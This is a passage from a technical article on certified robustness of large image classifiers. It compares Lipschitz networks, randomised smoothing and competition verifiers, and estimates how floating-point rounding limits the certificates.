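The last two approaches could be combined. A Rocq theorem could supply the deviation bound d for every score at all inputs within ε of a given input, and Marabou could search those inputs for a real-arithmetic margin of 2d or less. If Marabou finds none and the Imandra checker accepts its proof, the deployed margin is positive for all of those inputs. Both the deviation bound and the real-arithmetic margin would then have machine-checked proofs, though for now only for networks about as small as the two that Desmartin and colleagues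 tested.

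## What can be guaranteed for large image models

Desmartin and colleagues checked proofs for networks with at most 137 ReLUs, while modern image classifiers have millions or billions of weights. The standard test for such classifiers is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

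Repeatability is the easiest of the four guarantees to get for large image models, since fixing the batch size, chip and software version is usually enough. Useful deviation bounds are much harder to get. Those that Geyer and colleagues computed for ResNet-18 became too loose to use. Real-arithmetic certificates exist for a large share of ImageNet, and randomised smoothing is a possible way to get certificates for deployed models.

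### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-constrained networks with up to two billion parameters and compared them with LiResNet, which two of the three researchers helped develop in 2023, and BRONet, which Bo-Han Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The table's smoothing result comes from a 2022 paper by Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues. The last row shows the largest network in this year's international verification competition.

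Radii are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1, except in the last row. Training times are in minutes per pass through the training images on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Uncertified accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Cost | Deployed rounding covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% | training 5.3 min | no |
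| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | training 10.5 min | no |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | no |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% | training 8.9 min | no |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | training 17.8 min | no |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% | training 5.3 min | no |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | training 17.8 min | no |
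| Smoothed classifier with diffusion denoiser | 857 million | 1 | 77% | 54% | thousands of runs per image | yes, with sound noise |
| VGG-16 in the competition | 138 million | one pixel to all pixels | not measured | not measured | 20 min limit per problem, on average | no, for most tools |

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying an image with a Lipschitz network takes a single run. However, these networks have lower standard accuracy. The best of them classifies 57% of photographs correctly, while ordinary ImageNet networks exceed 80%.

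Increasing network size has helped less than the table might suggest. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the smaller radius is 3 percentage points higher than BRONet's, but this compares it with BRONet trained without generated images. With those images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters, although LipNeXt is still clearly ahead in uncertified accuracy. LipNeXt's lead is much larger at radius 1, but the only other Lipschitz network to compare it with there is LiResNet.

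Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised verified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing depth from 32 to 128 layers, at a fixed width of 2,048, raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Widening layers therefore improves verified robust accuracy more than adding layers does, but the widest layers also have the largest rounding bounds.

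### Layers that preserve length

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so certifiers multiply the layers' norms to get an upper bound. This bound is usually loose, but it becomes tight enough to be useful if every layer has norm one and shrinks vectors as little as possible.

Orthogonal matrices are the ones that never change a vector's length. LiResNet only pushes its norms down during training, and it estimates them by power iteration, whose estimates approach the true norm from below. BRONet builds norm-one convolutions with Fourier transforms, which require complex numbers and prevent it from fully using fast low-precision hardware.

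LipNeXt avoids convolutions altogether. Each of its 32 blocks does the following:

1. Add a learned number to every image position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix.
3. Move a quarter of the channels by one position, in equal parts up, down, left and right.
4. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

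The moves in step 3 replace convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter that acts on one channel and preserves the length of every image, with the edges wrapped around, can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour, for instance, does not preserve length, because it would turn a pattern of alternating 1 and −1 into zeros.

Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a matrix A, which would preserve orthogonality exactly. When A is small enough, however, the software replaces the exponential with I + A + A²/2. If a is the spectral norm of A, this approximation can increase the layer's norm by a factor of up to about 1 + a⁴/8. At the largest a for which the software uses the approximation, this growth is less than one part in a million per update. Once per pass through the training images,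 the software resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

The certificates then treat the norm as exactly one, and Hu and colleagues make no allowance for rounding. With float32 weights, the resulting error should be tiny. It would be larger on a device that stored the matrices in bfloat16, the 16-bit format Hu and colleagues use for training, which has float32's range but only 8 significant bits. A rough estimate that treats the rounding errors as random is that each norm would rise by about 0.2% and the product over 64 matrices by about 15%. The true certified radii would be correspondingly smaller. A certifier can avoid this error by using Gram iteration to compute upper bounds on the norms of the stored matrices.

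### Smoothing with a denoiser

Randomised smoothing does better at radius 1 because it can use a strong ordinary classifier. A classifier trained on clean photographs fails on noisy ones, so Carlini and colleagues first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and classify the cleaned image. At a radius of 0.5, this gave a verified robust accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, up from the 49% Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019.

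The denoiser counts as part of the classifier being smoothed, so the smoothing proof also covers the denoiser's rounding, under the conditions given earlier. The noise must still be sound. Voráček and Hein tested their integer noise with an ordinary ResNet-50, but it should also work with a denoiser, because any rescaling the denoiser needs can be done after the noisy pixels are drawn. A certificate obtained this way would cover deployed execution for a network of nearly a billion parameters, far more than any other method in this field can cover.

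Hu and colleagues object that smoothing certificates are only probabilistic, with a false-certificate rate of up to 0.1%, and that reducing this rate requires many more noisy copies. The second objection seems overstated. In the earlier example with 100,000 unanimous votes, making the failure probability a thousand times smaller reduced the radius by less than 5%. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger. Because each image requires thousands of runs, most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test images, which leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points in a figure like 54%.

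### What the verification competition covers

Bound-propagation verifiers can analyse networks not designed for certification, and they have become good at analysing small ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

VGG-16 is the only full-size ImageNet classifier among the benchmarks. Its 18 problems allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Solving some of them proves or refutes those particular properties but doesn't measure certified accuracy. The other photographic benchmarks use much smaller networks. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of smaller photographs in 200 classes, have at most 3.8 million parameters, and the vision transformers have at most 76,000.

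The best accuracy figures for this kind of verifier come from networks trained to be easy to verify. On TinyImageNet, a seven-layer convolutional network classified 41.21% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN verified 27.81% at a radius of 1/255 per pixel. For a wider version, the figures were 41.89% and 28.35%. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts across six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

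The treatment of rounding is also unsettled, and the competition's rules on it have changed. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the network to be run with ONNX Runtime on a CPU and the counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output misses the required violation by at most 10^-4, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

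Proofs are not checked against the deployed execution in a comparable way, although Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that their entrant is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only in CPU mode.

### Why size makes rounding harder to bound

The ResNet-18 bounds failed because of depth, but width matters too, especially at low precision. LipNeXt's layers add up n = 4,096 or 5,792 products, so n · u is about 2 or 3 in float16, and Murray's certifier rejects any layer where n · u reaches 1. In bfloat16 it would be 16 or 23. With float32 accumulators it falls below 0.0004, but the bound still grows faster than the width, because the dot-product factor is proportional to n and the norm of |W| for a dense orthogonal matrix is proportional to √n. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels therefore makes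 a layer's rounding term eight times as large.

Large images raise the rounding charge relative to the radius, as CIFAR-10 already showed on a smaller scale. Murray compared the average rounding allowance with the average L · ε on three networks:

| Network | Input length divided by ε | Rounding allowance divided by L · ε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, 512 neurons per layer | 52 | 0.17 |
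| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

An ImageNet photograph whose values are typically around 0.5 has length 194, about 1,370 times a radius of 36/255. This ratio is nearly seven times the ratio for CIFAR-10.

Large networks also contain operations that Murray's theory does not yet cover, such as softmax, smooth activations and separate normalisation steps. In transformers, the attention mechanism has no simple Lipschitz bound even in real arithmetic. The competition's vision transformers are shallow and narrow, and they replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training is a fixed scaling and shift.

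A user may not know the summation order or the accumulator. Some bounds hold for every order, but they are much looser at this width, and tensor cores do not round to nearest.

### An estimate for 50 layers

A simple model shows how much each of these obstacles matters. It is a 50-layer network without biases, and its input has length 194. Each layer multiplies the 4,096 channels at every image position by a square matrix and then applies ReLU or an absolute value. The depth is similar to that of LipNeXt, whose 32 blocks need two multiplications each.

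Suppose first that every matrix has spectral norm 1. The norm of |W| can then be as large as √4096 = 64, and for a dense orthogonal matrix it is typically about 51. In float32 with an unknown summation order, γ is about 0.00024, so 64γ is about 0.0156. In the layer recursion, the sum of the signal's length and the deviation bound can therefore grow by a factor of 1.0156 per layer, or 2.17 over 50 layers. The signal is never longer than 194, so the deviation is at most (2.17 − 1) × 194, or about 230.

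If every matrix has norm 2 instead, both the signal and the deviation can double at each layer, so the final bound is 2^50 (about 10^15) times as large. The table gives the bound for several kinds of arithmetic, all with rounding to nearest.

| Stored values | Accumulator and order | Deviation bound, norm 1 | Deviation bound, norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | float32, any order | 240 | overflow possible |
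| float16 | float64, any order | 4.8 | overflow possible |
| float32 | float32, any order | 230 | 3 × 10^17 |
| float32 | float32, pairwise | 0.52 | 6 × 10^14 |
| float32 | float64, any order | 0.0006 | 7 × 10^11 |
| float64 | float64, any order | 3 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^8 |

To see which of these bounds would be good enough, suppose the last layer gives each class a unit-length row perpendicular to the others. Each margin in the norm-one network then has Lipschitz constant L = √2, and L · ε is 0.20 at a radius of 36/255. The certificate must allow for rounding at both x and x', so the allowance is roughly 2√2 times the deviation bound.

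Norm-one layers are not enough on their own, because they stop earlier errors from growing but each layer still adds new error in proportion to the norm of |W|, which can be large even when W is orthogonal. In plain float32 the allowance would be about 640, over 3,000 times L · ε. If the device is known to add pairwise, the allowance falls to 1.5, which is still seven times L · ε at this radius and about equal to L · ε at radius 1.

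Using float32 values with float64 accumulators reduces the allowance to 0.0016, less than 1% of L · ε. The float64 accumulators add almost no error, so the remaining error comes mainly from rounding each finished result once to float32. That rounding error is relative to the result, not to the sum of the products' absolute values, so the factor of 64 disappears along with the factor of 4,096.

Wide accumulators help less when the stored values have low precision. They are still far better than float16 accumulators, which would give a bound of more than 130 digits. But even with exact sums, storing each layer's output in float16 would allow a deviation of 4.8 after 50 layers, and storing it in bfloat16 would allow about 42. Both are far too large for these radii.

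With norms of 2, L · ε is about 2 × 10^14. No image has a margin that large, so the certificate fails even in real arithmetic. The rounding allowance grows by the same factor, so it remains the same fraction of L · ε. In float16, the network might also overflow at the ninth layer, where the signal's norm could reach 99,000.

Typical errors are much smaller than the any-order float32 bounds. If rounding errors have random signs, a dot product in the norm-one network is usually off by no more than about u times the length of its input. The 4,096 errors at one position then add up to about 64u times that length, and errors from 50 layers combine to about √50 times as much. In float32 the total is about 0.005, some 40,000 times below the worst-case bound of 230, and only a small part of it would change a particular margin. An ordinary float32 run of a norm-one network is therefore almost certainly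 accurate enough for the certificates to hold in practice, except for images that barely qualify. The estimate does not make them deployed certificates, because it assumes random signs and an attacker chooses the input.

A proof nevertheless seems feasible for a network like LipNeXt. Its shifts and absolute values are exact, and Murray's theory covers the kind of matrix products it uses. The theory would need extra terms for the position numbers added in each block and for the pooling step near the end, which computes square roots of sums of squares. Those sums contain no negative terms, so nothing cancels and the relative error stays small.

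The one-off norm computation would be slow but feasible. Murray's laptop took 192 seconds for a HIGGS network with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. By extrapolation, 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 would take between half a day and a few days. Slow inference would be the bigger problem, because float64 accumulation is much slower than the 16-bit arithmetic GPUs are built for. The float64 matrix units described earlier would at least allow a standard rounding bound.

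### What a ball of pixel changes leaves out

The certified changes are small. In an 8-bit ImageNet photograph, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 levels out of 255, or 1,296 of the 150,528 values to change by one level each. Brightening the whole photograph by one level would be unnoticeable, but it moves the image a distance of 1.52, which is outside even the ball of radius 1.

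Ordinary changes in a scene, such as rain, fog, a different time of day or a step to one side, alter most pixels by many levels, far more than a certificate covers. A certificate for one photograph therefore does not apply to the next one from the same camera.

Verifiers can handle some of these changes if a formula or another network describes them. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the verifier certifies indoor object recognition while a camera moves. The images are 32 by 56 pixels and fall into 20 classes, and the camera may move around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotate 0.00025 degrees. In another, a generative network feeds images to an MNIST classifier, and the verifier varies the generator's few inputs instead of the pixels, which covers slanted versions of a digit. The proof covers only the images that this generator can produce, and nobody has a comparable description of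 all the ways weather can change a street.

An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes for every photograph, even when the object shown belongs to none of them. The answer is then wrong, but it still gets a certificate if the margin is large enough. The certificate is correct because it guarantees only that no small change to the pixels will alter the answer.
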